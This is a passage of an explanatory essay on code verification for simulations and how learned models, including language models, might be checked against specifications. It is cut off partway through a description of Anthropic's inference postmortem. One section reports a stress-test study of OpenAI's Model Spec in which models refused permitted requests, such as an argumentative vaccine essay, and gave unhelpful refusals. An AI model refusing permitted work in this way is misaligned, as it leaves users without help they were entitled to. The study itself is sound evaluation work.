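# What can replace code verification for learned models that have no governing equations

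## What code verification does for a simulation

Code verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve. Engineers and physicists use it on simulations, such as programs that calculate how air flows past a wing, how heat spreads through a wall or how fast a glacier slides. In these cases the equations existed before the program, so a checker can work out the correct output independently and compare it with what the program produces.

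Scientists now use learned models for many of the same tasks as conventional simulations. A learned model is a function, usually a neural network, with parameters fitted to data. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes conventional simulation as deductive, because its builder derives equations from conservation laws, and learned modeling as inductive, because its builder starts from examples of inputs and outputs. Many learned models have no governing equations, meaning equations written down beforehand for the program to solve, so code verification has nothing to compare them with. A suitable replacement depends on what code verification does for a simulation, which is more than catching typing errors.

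### From equations to output

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The program calculates each state of a system from the one before. Agent-based simulations, which are common in the social sciences, have no overall equation, and each individual follows its own local rules. Code verification as engineers practise it developed around simulations of differential equations.

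Jakeman and colleagues use the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as a running example. The modeller starts with governing equations for flowing ice, either the nonlinear Stokes equations or the shallow-shelf approximation, a simplification that takes less computation. These equations describe thickness and velocity at every point and instant, which is more than any computer can store, so the modeller picks a numerical method. In the glacier study, that method divides the ice into small elements, lets thickness and velocity vary linearly across each element, and advances time in finite steps. A programmer turns the method into code, which takes starting conditions and a step size and produces a large table of numbers.

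Each stage can introduce errors. The equations may be the wrong ones for ice. The numerical method introduces discretization error even when the code is correct, because finite elements and steps only approximate a continuous equation. The code may also contain programming mistakes. *Eilmer* (2022), a paper on a solver for hypersonic flow, gives as examples a misspelled variable, an unintended logical comparison and a mistake in a formula.

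Code verification checks for mistakes in the code. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular calculation whose exact answer is unknown. Validation compares the model with real-world observations for a stated purpose. Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, describes verification as solving the chosen equations correctly and validation as choosing the correct equations. Some philosophers doubt that scientists can separate the two in practice, but the definitions are clear enough to use.

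Code verification comes before solution verification because, as Roy points out, it makes no sense to estimate a program's numerical error when mistakes in the program affect that error. Validation comes last. A team verifies its code once for each set of options, at least for smooth problems, but has to repeat solution verification for every simulation that differs much from the previous ones.

A 1991 IEEE definition called code verification a formal proof of program correctness. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) defines it less strictly, as activities that "establish confidence, through the collection of evidence" that the model and the algorithms are working correctly (quoted in Knupp and Ober, 2008, *A Code Verification Checklist*). Practice follows the ASME definition. Roy thinks a formal proof for a simulation code will probably not be found, and the methods below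 supply strong evidence instead.

### Order of accuracy

Roy ranks four tests by rigour. In the weakest, an expert judges whether the output seems right. The second checks whether the error against an exact solution is small. The third refines the grid or the time step and checks whether the error shrinks towards zero. The strictest also checks whether the error shrinks at the right rate.

That rate is the order of accuracy. For a small step h, the error E of a sound program behaves like

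E ≈ C · h^p

where C is a constant that depends on the problem and p is the order. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method and quarters the error of a second-order one. Theory supplies the value of p in advance. In Roy's example, a simple scheme for the heat equation, the analyst expands each temperature in the scheme as a Taylor series and collects whatever the original equation does not account for. The leading leftovers are proportional to the time step and to the square of the grid spacing, so the scheme is first order in time and second order in space. This is the formal order. The observed order comes from running the program at two step sizes and comparing the errors:

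p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln(h_coarse / h_fine)

A weight on a spring makes a small worked example. Let x be its position and y its velocity, in units that give the equations dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, and start it at (1, 0). The exact solution is x = cos t, y = −sin t, so the point (x, y) travels round a circle of radius 1. Euler's method, the simplest numerical method there is, computes the current rates of change and holds them fixed for one step:

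x_new = x + h·y, y_new = y − h·x

Each step neglects a term of size about h²/2. Reaching t = 10 takes 10/h steps, so the neglected terms add up to a multiple of h, and the formal order is 1. The constant can also be calculated for this problem. Each Euler step multiplies the point's distance from the origin by √(1 + h²), so 10/h steps multiply it by roughly e^(5h). For small h, the point should end up about 5h too far out.

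The table gives the distance between the computed and the exact state at t = 10. The last two columns come from a program with one typing error, in which the second equation reads dy/dt = −1.01x.

| Step h | Error, correct program | Observed order | Error, 1 mistyped as 1.01 | Observed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.646 | | 0.656 | |
| 0.05 | 0.284 | 1.19 | 0.293 | 1.16 |
| 0.025 | 0.133 | 1.09 | 0.147 | 1.00 |
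| 0.0125 | 0.064 | 1.05 | 0.086 | 0.77 |
| 0.00625 | 0.032 | 1.02 | 0.063 | 0.45 |
| 0.003125 | 0.016 | 1.01 | 0.056 | 0.18 |
| 0.0015625 | 0.008 | 1.01 | 0.053 | 0.06 |

The correct program's observed order settles towards 1, as it should. The faulty program looks fine for the first three rows, and its observed order of 1.00 in the third row looks better than the correct program's. Then its error stops falling at about 0.052. The mistyped spring is slightly too stiff and oscillates at √1.01 ≈ 1.005 radians per unit of time instead of 1, so by t = 10 it is about 0.05 radians ahead, and smaller steps don't remove that difference. At coarse steps, Euler's own error is large enough to hide the typo, so a single comparison, or two coarse ones, would have missed it.

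The faulty program still converges, at first order, to the exact solution of the equation with 1.01 in it, so someone who compared its runs only with its own finest run would find no error. The checker can detect the typo because they have the intended equation, and a solution to it, from a source outside the program.

### The method of manufactured solutions

Few equations of practical interest have an exact solution as simple as cos t. In those that do, the terms that most need testing often vanish. Roy's example is Couette flow, the flow between two parallel plates when one of them slides. The velocity changes linearly across the gap, so the viscous term, which is a second derivative of velocity, is zero. A program with an error in that term could still pass the test.

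Patrick Roache and Stanly Steinberg proposed in 1984 to work backwards. One chooses the answer first and then alters the equation until the chosen answer solves it. Roache (2019), in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*, demonstrates this on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for the equations of fluid flow:

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − α·∂²u/∂x² = 0

Pick a function, say U = A + sin(x − Ct). It does not solve Burgers' equation. Substituting it into the left-hand side leaves a remainder, to which the first term contributes −C·cos(x − Ct), the second [A + sin(x − Ct)]·cos(x − Ct) and the third α·sin(x − Ct). Their sum is the source term:

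Q = −C·cos(x − Ct) + [A + sin(x − Ct)]·cos(x − Ct) + α·sin(x − Ct)

The checker then replaces the zero on the right-hand side with Q. By construction, U exactly solves this modified equation, and it also supplies the initial and boundary values. The checker adds Q to the program, leaves the rest of the code unchanged, and runs it on successively finer grids. Subtracting U from each output gives the error on that grid. The checker uses the errors from two grids to calculate an observed order, then compares it with the formal order. If the programmer made a mistake in the viscous term, the program solves a different equation, for which Q is the wrong source, and refining the grid will not bring its output to U at the expected rate.

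Roy recommends building U from smooth functions such as sines and exponentials, with no derivative that vanishes and no term that dwarfs the others. Roache warns against a sum of one function of t, one of x and one of y, because every mixed derivative of such a sum is zero and any mixed-derivative term in the equations goes untested. Errors from rounding and unfinished iteration must also stay small, at most a hundredth of the discretization error by Roy's rule of thumb, or they will corrupt the observed order. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which describes a system that generates solver code automatically, reports a mild example of this problem. Its developers tested schemes of order 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 against a manufactured solution, and the twelfth-order plot contained an anomaly that they attributed to the limits of machine precision.

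### What the method catches

The method can detect subtle errors, though newcomers tend to doubt it. Roache reports that people who have used it complain that it is too sensitive. For example, a less accurate formula at a single boundary point may barely change the size of the error but still reduce the whole solution to first-order accuracy.

In *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, Roy, Nelson and colleagues (2004) applied the method to two working flow codes, Premo and Wind. For frictionless flow they used five grids, from 9 × 9 to 129 × 129 points, and the error fell by a factor of four at each refinement, which matches the codes' formal second-order accuracy. They also found mistakes. In one, setting an option to zero also removed a gradient term, which reduced the code to first order. In another, an option for constant rotation was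 active by accident and produced an error that did not shrink at the expected rate as the grid was refined.

Deliberately adding coding errors gives a cleaner measure of how sensitive code verification is. In *Manufactured Solutions for the Method-of-Moments Implementation of the Electric-Field Integral Equation* (2020), Freno and colleagues added four to an electromagnetics program. One raised the weights in a numerical integration by 1%, enough to make the integrals inconsistent. Another slowed the program's convergence to the right answer, so checking only whether the numerical error went to zero would have missed it. They caught it because the numerical error decreased at first order when it should have decreased faster.

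Salari and Knupp, whose Sandia report *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000) set out the procedure in detail, ran its best-known trial as a blind test. Knupp inserted mistakes into a fluid-dynamics code that Salari had written and verified, and Salari tested it without knowing what had changed. Roache reports 21 cases, including one with no mistake. The method exposed all ten of the coding errors that would have affected accuracy. It did not detect several others, as theory predicts, because they had no effect on the order of convergence. Ten errors is a small sample, and Knupp, who inserted them, was also an advocate of the method. Still, the code solved the full Navier-Stokes equations (the standard equations of viscous flow) with many options, and a miss would have been easy to see.

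Passing code verification does not rule out mistakes that make a program slow or fragile without changing its answers. The test covers only the options that the manufactured solution exercises, and shocks and other discontinuities need extra work. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) accordingly limits the statement of correctness to the conditions of the study, meaning its inputs, geometry, boundary conditions and quantities of interest.

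Comparing one program's output with another's is a weaker check, and the National Research Council declines to call it verification. The other program may never have passed a test, or may be solving a slightly different problem. Roy adds that new codes are often derived from old ones, so both can share a flaw.

### What a passed check provides

A simulation gains five things by passing an order-of-accuracy test, and a substitute might supply only some of them.

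1. The check locates faults. When the observed order comes out wrong, Roy and colleagues look at where in the domain the error is largest, and they switch off parts of the manufactured solution, such as the viscous terms, until the discrepancy goes away. That narrows the search to a few lines of code. The alternative is reading the source, and Roache's first test case ran to about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran that he says nobody could have checked by eye.

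2. It needs no observations. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), on a toolkit for simulating plasmas, calls code verification a purely mathematical exercise. The manufactured solution does not even have to be physically possible. Roache also tests Burgers' equation with sin(t)·eˣ, which resembles no real flow and is, he says, equally valuable. A team can therefore verify a program for conditions that no one has ever measured.

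3. It gives the rate at which error will shrink. That knowledge carries over to problems with no known answer, where it becomes the basis of solution verification. For a first-order method, the difference between a run and one at half the step is roughly the error left in the finer run. The spring shows how well this works: the states at steps 0.025 and 0.0125 lie 0.069 apart, and the true error of the finer run is 0.064. The user gets an error estimate without the exact solution, and knows how much more computing would halve it.

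4. It lets the program inherit the support that the theory has. Physicists have tested conservation of mass and momentum in countless settings that have nothing to do with any particular program. If the program solves those equations correctly, that evidence counts in its favour too. Roache describes how an undetected bug breaks the link. A team may believe that it has validated model M1 when its code contains an error E1, and what agreed with the experiment was M1 + E1, a model nobody wrote down and nobody else can reproduce. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that trusting the assumptions built into a simulation is at best necessary for relying on its results, and they name verification and validation among the further sources of reliability.

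5. It makes repair local. Whoever finds 1.01 where the equation has 1 changes one number, reruns the test, and sees the error fall as it should. The other terms of the equations stay as they were. The National Research Council advises testing the building blocks of a code separately and keeping the verification problems in a permanent test suite, so that after each repair the team can confirm that what worked before still works.

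## Whether a learned model has anything to be verified against

In the spring program, 1.01 was a mistake because the intended equation had a 1 in that place. The same code would have been correct for a slightly stiffer spring. Verifying a program requires a specification, a statement of what the outputs should be that doesn't depend on the program itself. Governing equations are one kind of specification, and tax law is another, for a program that fills in tax returns. So a learned model without governing equations might have some other kind of specification.

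### What makes a statement a specification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes a specification from the intention behind it. A customer's intention may be to have a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. A specification would require the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming number against it and block any matches. A tester could check the app against each of these requirements, even though they are written in ordinary English.

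The entry quotes a definition by the philosopher Raymond Turner: "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Jurisdiction means that when the artefact disagrees with the specification, the artefact has to change. By contrast, people correct a descriptive model when it disagrees with the thing it describes. Turner admits that his definition is idealized, because people also revise specifications that turn out to be too expensive, physically impossible or not what the customer meant.

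The ice-flow equations in the Humboldt Glacier study both specify what the program should compute and describe the glacier. Measurements of the ice can correct that description, and they could correct a learned model of the glacier too. But the learned model would have no specification to be verified against unless someone supplied one.

### Rules instead of equations

In an agent-based simulation, the rules for individuals can serve as the specification. Suppose each household on a grid moves when fewer than a third of its neighbours belong to its own group, the kind of rule the economist Thomas Schelling used to study segregation. A checker can place a household among eight neighbours and test whether it moves when two of them belong to its own group and stays when three do. Neither check needs an equation or any data about a real city.

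Anzola's *The Theory-Practice Gap in the Evaluation of Agent-Based Social Simulations* describes how modellers usually check their code. They compare the program with a conceptual model, the description they had before writing the code, which may be prose, diagrams, mathematics or an outline of the program. Another check, corner testing, uses extreme settings. If a run with no agents still produces signs of interaction, the code has a fault, such as data left over from an earlier run. They also run the program with parameter values for which they already know what should happen.

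Independent reimplementation is a stricter check. A second team writes its own program from the same description, and a difference in the results points to a mistake in one program or a gap in the description. Such gaps are easy to leave. For example, the household rule doesn't specify whether everyone moves at once or in turn, or what a household with no neighbours does, so two careful programmers could decide differently. Anzola reports that modellers have noticeable difficulty replicating each other's work, partly because some of the conceptual model is never coded.

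He concludes that the field should give up verification as a separate category, call the technical fixes debugging and treat the rest as validation. Conceptual models range from a loose statement of goals to an outline that matches the program almost line for line. Modellers don't always defer to them, and when a known scenario comes out wrong, they may change the conceptual model instead of the program. The conceptual model then has no jurisdiction in Turner's sense. But the written rule gives a definite right answer for the household with two like neighbours, without any observation of a city. A program can be verified against rules to the extent that they are definite, and the same would be true of a learned model if someone wrote rules for it.

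### The case against calling a learned model correct

The philosophers Nicola Angius and Alessio Plebe argued in 2023 that correctness is the wrong standard for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Using autonomous vehicles as their case study, they contrast coding with what they call curing, where developers influence a model's behaviour mainly through its training data. They argue that a trained network's behaviour depends much more on this curated data than on the algorithms, which, unlike ordinary code, do not comply with a requested specification. They also argue that the network does not implement a specification under any available definition that ties an artefact's function to its designers' intentions. They conclude that developers can judge a network's validity by experiment but cannot judge its correctness.

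The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the levels of a conventional system as intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and execution, and each level has to satisfy the one before it. The developers of a pedestrian detector have an intention, but their next step is to collect pictures rather than write a specification. The algorithm they write adjusts the network's parameters and contains nothing about pedestrians. Nobody writes down a procedure for recognizing a pedestrian, so there is no such procedure to verify the network against.

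Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain the gap in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* by arguing that people turn to machine learning because they have no specification. In their example, a competition to caption photographs, human judges rated the captions and could disagree. But a tax return is either right or wrong. A tax program that got 98% of returns right would count as broken, while developers might be happy with 30% on a hard learning problem.

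Without a specification, it can be hard to tell which part of a learned system caused an error. Besmira Nushi and colleagues analyzed a captioning system with three learned parts. The first listed the objects in a photograph, the second wrote 500 sentences about them and ranked them, and the third picked one. For a photograph with no blender in it, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first part had detected a blender with low confidence, the second had used it in a sentence ranked 108th, and the third had picked that sentence anyway. No specification settled which part was at fault. For another photograph, correcting the list of objects by hand made the caption worse.

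Angius and Plebe's argument depends largely on how a network is created. A verification test, however, compares a program with a specification, regardless of how the program was produced. A flow solver made by shuffling instructions at random would pass if it solved the equations at the right order of accuracy. Similarly, a network may fail to be an implementation in the philosophers' sense and still meet, or violate, an independently written specification. Their conclusion holds for tasks that have no such specification.

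Developers can also know that a model is wrong without having written a specification. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes how developers trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest scans early in the pandemic. They used a common set of children's scans as the control group, so the networks learned to tell adults from children. Angius and Plebe could call this a failure of validity, since the networks fitted their data but did not work for the intended purpose. But the developers could have written down part of what they wanted, for instance that being an adult must not be enough for a positive result. The paper argues for stating and verifying such requirements.

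### The model as its own specification

Christian Kästner reached a similar conclusion by a different route in a 2020 essay called "Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering". Requirements engineering means finding out what users need and writing it down. *Requirements and Risks*, a student presentation by El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020), summarizes his argument that a learned model is itself a specification, because it defines what the system should do. If the code that runs the model is right and the result is still wrong, the fault may lie in the model. Training then resembles gathering requirements, since both need relevant and representative sources and both may have to balance what users want against laws on privacy, fairness or security. Testing a trained model is validation, because it shows whether the specification suits its users.

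This is right about the relation between a model's parameters and the code that runs it, because the parameters specify what the code should compute. If an engineer moves a network to a phone and the phone gives different answers, the phone's code is at fault. But when a network labels a dog as a muffin, the developers retrain the network, so in this case the network is a descriptive model, not a specification. And if a network is its own specification, it satisfies that specification whatever it computes, just as the program with 1.01 perfectly specifies itself. Kästner's view therefore leaves nothing to verify in the model unless some other statement specifies what the model should compute.

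Kästner's later paper with Kang and Apel allows for such statements. It points out that most ordinary software has informal, partial or unwritten specifications, which engineers can fill in when a dispute arises. Developers can also state some requirements for a learned model formally, such as a fairness condition. The paper therefore rejects the idea that ordinary software and learned models sit at opposite ends of a scale. Safety engineers already work with requirements for learned models. In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson define verification as producing auditable evidence that a model will keep meeting its requirements for inputs outside the training data, and they list encoding those requirements as one of its activities.

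### Where the requirements come from

Manganini, in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, finds the standard of correctness in a system's users. One of her examples is a pair of traffic lights at a crossroads, with this specification:

□ (North = Red ∨ East = Red)

The box means "always" and ∨ means "or", so at every moment at least one light must be red. The formula doesn't determine what its symbols mean, even though it looks complete and testable. Manganini argues, following Saul Kripke's work on rules and meaning, that nothing in the designer's mind determines it either. She therefore holds that a system works correctly when the requirements of the various people who use it converge in the setting where they use it. She thinks this suits machine learning, where requirements pass between many people and change in response to the model's outputs.

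Her account explains how the Covid-19 networks could be wrong without a specification, but it gives a checker less to work with than an equation does. Users' requirements can conflict, and if they change, a correct model becomes incorrect even if its parameters stay the same. Someone also has to find out what the users agree on and put it in a form that others can test. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for this, notes that the field still lacks a systematic process driven by both stakeholders' needs and the constraints of development.

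Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that developers need specifications even when they have plenty of data. Their example is robustness, the property that a small change to an input makes only a small change to the output. A well-known failure of robustness is an image classifier that changes its answer after a change to the pixels too slight for a person to see. For a network f and a particular input x̂, robustness means:

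for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here ‖ ‖ measures distance, and ε and δ are small constants. The condition must hold for every x, and a photograph has an enormous number of slightly altered versions, almost none of them in any data set. A network can therefore fit all its examples and still lack the property. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone. Developers often add altered images to the training data, but then someone has already decided which alterations should make no difference. That decision is a specification, even if it exists only as a line in the training code.

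Robustness is a partial specification because it constrains a network's outputs without fixing them. For example, a network that gave the same answer to every image would be perfectly robust. Robustness is an unreasonable requirement for an image on the border between two categories, and one variant allows exceptions there. Developers also don't want to require it for every possible array of pixels, since most arrays are noise that the network will never receive. They can't precisely define the inputs it will receive, so they usually require robustness in small regions around the training examples, which means that the data determine where a rule written by people applies.

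### What different models can be checked against

Learned models differ widely in what their developers can use as a reference.

| Learned model | Available reference | What the reference leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | The parent simulation | Whether the parent is right |
| Network that sorts numbers | A full definition of sorting | Nothing about the output |
| Weather model | Some physical laws | Which of many lawful forecasts is right |
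| Image classifier | Human judgement | Images that nobody has judged |
| Language model | At most a written behaviour document | Cases where the text conflicts or is unclear |

A surrogate is a learned model that developers train to reproduce the outputs of an existing simulation, its parent, usually to save computing time. They can check the surrogate by running the parent on any input it accepts and comparing the results. The surrogate also reproduces the parent's errors. A perfect surrogate of the spring program with a step of 0.1 would be 0.646 away from the exact solution at t = 10, as its parent is, so it would be correct as a surrogate but wrong as a solution of the equations. Since the parent's equations still exist, a checker can compare the surrogate with both the parent and the equations.

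Sorting can be defined completely. No number in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The second condition is needed because a network that always returned 1, 2, 3 would meet the first. This definition applies equally to a learned network and a hand-written program, so Angius and Plebe's conclusion cannot cover every neural network. Their conclusion does cover most useful networks, because someone who can define a task this fully can usually program it directly. Surrogates are an exception, since people build them for speed.

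Physical laws rule out some forecasts but don't determine which one is right. For example, a weather model must not create air from nothing, but a forecast that tomorrow's atmosphere will be identical to today's meets that condition. Similarly, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks have written properties that cover only certain situations.

People can usually judge a picture without being able to state the rule they are using. Where they agree, their judgements serve as a specification for an image classifier, but only for the pictures they have looked at.

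### Written behaviour documents

Most requests to a language model have no single right answer. Some developers write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how their models should behave, and use them in training. If a model departs from the document, the developer has grounds to retrain it, so the document has jurisdiction in Turner's sense. How much of the model's behavior can be verified against the document depends on how definite the document is.

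Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed spec public at the time. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Adding versions that leaned towards one value or the other brought the total to more than 410,000.

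Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored the answers on each of two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value, used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. They expected high disagreement to reveal weak places in the document, especially among OpenAI's five models, which OpenAI had trained to follow the same text.

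Three evaluator models then rated the five OpenAI models' answers against the whole Model Spec as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer was flagged if a majority of evaluators did not rate it compliant. The table gives the results for three random samples of 1,000 requests.

| Sample | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
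| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The evaluators flagged all five OpenAI models on 9.7% of the requests where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the requests where disagreement was low. If one evaluator's objection is enough to flag a model, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

Zhang and colleagues take the last column as a sign of faults in the document, reasoning that if five different answers all fail, the document may allow no acceptable answer. This evidence is indirect because the study did not count contradictions in the text. Every request was also designed to cause a conflict, so the 1.1% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Five models with similar training can also make the same mistake. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than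 good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension in the document here, but the models could equally have violated it.

The individual cases are better evidence. Some requests had both a legitimate research use and a possible harmful one. Answering them risked breaking the safety rules, but refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. In other cases the document allowed too wide a range of answers. When a user asked how to build self-defence weapons from household items, every model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The evaluators passed them all because the document gave no grounds for preferring the more helpful answers.

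The evaluators often disagreed about what the text required. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. They agreed on 67.5% of the answers, compared with about half if they had flagged answers at random at those rates. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one that contained no false statements. o3 passed the answer, but Claude 4 Sonnet flagged it on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories breaks the rule on factual accuracy. The document did not specify whether an omission breaks that rule. Zhang and colleagues propose using such disagreements to find passages that need a clearer definition or another example, much as a failed replication can show agent-based modellers where their description of a model is incomplete.

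## Verifying the code that trains and runs the model

The program that trains a pedestrian detector has a specification, even though the detector itself may not. Developers write the training procedure as mathematics before they code it, so ordinary code verification applies. It also applies to the inference code, which computes the detector's outputs once training has fixed the parameters.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, set out the equations for a basic kind of network. Each layer multiplies its inputs a by a table of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed non-linear function Φ:

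a_new = Φ(W·a + b)

A loss function then measures how far the network's final outputs are from the right answers in the training data. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter. The optimizer uses it to adjust the parameters, in the simplest case by the rule

w_new = w − η · ∂loss/∂w

where η, the learning rate, sets how far each parameter moves. A checker can work out by hand what these formulas should give and compare the program's results. If w is 2, the derivative is 12 and η is 0.01, the new w must be 1.88. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right category. An untrained network that gives ten categories equal probability must therefore start with a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the categories are.

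Testers of ordinary code measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run, but this measure doesn't carry over to neural networks. Every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

### Checking the gradient

To check a coded derivative, a developer nudges one parameter up and down by a small step h and measures how much the loss L changes:

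[L(w + h) − L(w − h)] / 2h

Suppose the loss is w³. Its derivative is 3w², which is 12 at w = 2. With a step of h = 0.001, the central-difference formula gives (2.001³ − 1.999³) / 0.002 = 12.000001. If the programmer had typed 2w² for the derivative, the program would return 8. The extra 0.000001 is h², so halving the step quarters it, and the checker can test the order of accuracy as well as the value. The step can't be made arbitrarily small, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors.

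Checking the gradient numerically takes two calculations of the loss for each parameter, or two million for a network with a million parameters. Developers therefore usually run the check on a small version of the network or a random sample of its parameters. Most use libraries that derive the gradient automatically from the code for the loss, so the check matters most for operations that someone has differentiated by hand.

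A gradient check tests only whether the gradient matches the loss as coded. If the programmer typed w³ instead of the intended w², the coded derivative and the measured one would both be 12, and the check would pass. Finding that mistake requires knowing the intended formula, as did finding the 1.01 in the spring program.

### Recovering a known model

Jakeman and colleagues recommend a test of the whole training program that resembles the method of manufactured solutions. The tester gives a model random parameters, uses it to generate artificial data, and trains a new model of the same form on those data. The tester then compares the recovered parameters or predictions with the true ones, using data kept out of training.

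For example, a checker can generate five points from the line y = 2x + 1. A correct program recovers a slope of 2 and an intercept of 1. If the optimizer's code skips the intercept, the intercept stays at its starting value of 0. The gradient check still passes because the gradients are right, but training settles on the best line through the origin, y = 2.27x.

| x | True y | Faulty program's prediction |
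|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.82 |
| 4 | 9 | 9.09 |
| 5 | 11 | 11.36 |

The predictions are off by 0.36 on average. With real measurements and no known line, a developer could easily mistake that error for noise. Here the checker knows the parameters should be 2 and 1, so 2.27 and 0 are wrong.

For a neural network, it is better to compare predictions than parameters, because many sets of parameters describe the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the outputs unchanged. Jakeman and colleagues note that fitting a polynomial leaves no optimization error beyond machine precision, whereas training a neural network often stops short of the best fit. A correct program may therefore fail to recover the known network, which makes the result harder to interpret.

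A faulty program can also pass if the same code both generates the data and fits them, because a programming mistake in Φ then cancels out. Generating the data with a separately written program avoids this.

### Comparing implementations and repeating runs

Two programs that run the same network with the same parameters should give the same outputs, so comparing them works better than comparing two flow solvers, which may be solving slightly different problems. Rounding still causes small differences when the programs add numbers in different orders. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives 0, because the format can't hold −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000.

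*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using the activation function softsign, x / (1 + |x|), which always rises as x rises. In the paper's compiled code, softsign fell from 0.93750012 to 0.93750000 when x rose from 15.000012 to 15.000022, although the programmer had copied the formula correctly. A discrepancy this small can matter to a formal proof, but it would rarely change a prediction.

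Larger differences can come from the code around the network. Manino and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which an image classifier's accuracy varied by up to 6% across photographs from five phones. The cameras may explain some of that variation, but programs also differ in how they decode compressed images and resize them. A comparison should therefore start from the original file.

Another check is to repeat the training. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Jakeman and colleagues point out that the result depends on the seed, the starting parameters and the computing platform, and advise developers to report how much the error varies. If accuracy ranges from 91% to 93% across seeds, one run at 92% is weak evidence of whether yesterday's change broke the code. Repeating the training can't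 expose a fault that every run shares. For example, the program that skips the intercept arrives at 2.27 with any seed.

### Why training hides faults

Training partly makes up for mistakes in the code, because the optimizer adjusts whatever parameters it can to reduce the loss. In the straight-line example, the slope rose from 2 to 2.27 to compensate for the missing intercept. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite earlier studies that found only a fraction of the bugs in training programs cause crashes. Most of the bugs are logic errors or inconsistent settings that let the program finish and produce a model.

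A bug in the training code usually shows up as a slightly worse score, and nobody knows what the score should have been. A flow solver has a formal order of accuracy to meet, but Ben Braiek and Khomh argue that a training program has no equivalent. Even a correct program produces a model that makes errors, they note, and the number of errors depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the data.

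The tool TheDeepChecker tests properties of the training process before, during and after fitting. For example, the starting weights should be small random numbers. If they are all equal, the program still runs and learns something, but the units in a layer receive equal gradients and stay identical, so a layer of 100 units can do little more than a layer of one.

Ben Braiek and Khomh tested the tool on programs into which they had inserted one fault each, and on 20 real faulty programs, ten from Stack Overflow and ten from bug fixes on GitHub. They report that it detected a wide range of faults early in training and covered more kinds than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to training logs. They chose the programs themselves, so the comparison may favour their tool. Their tests still show that developers can look for faults in the training process without first deciding what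 counts as a good score.

### Three faults in running Claude

Inference code can also hide faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made its Claude language models give worse answers in August and early September 2025. They were in the software and settings used to run the models, so retraining would not have helped.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Requests affected |
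|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of those to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Unsuitable tokens received high probabilities, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | The most probable token could drop out | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

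A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token. To avoid nonsense, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to 99% or 99.9%, and picks one of them at random according to those probabilities.

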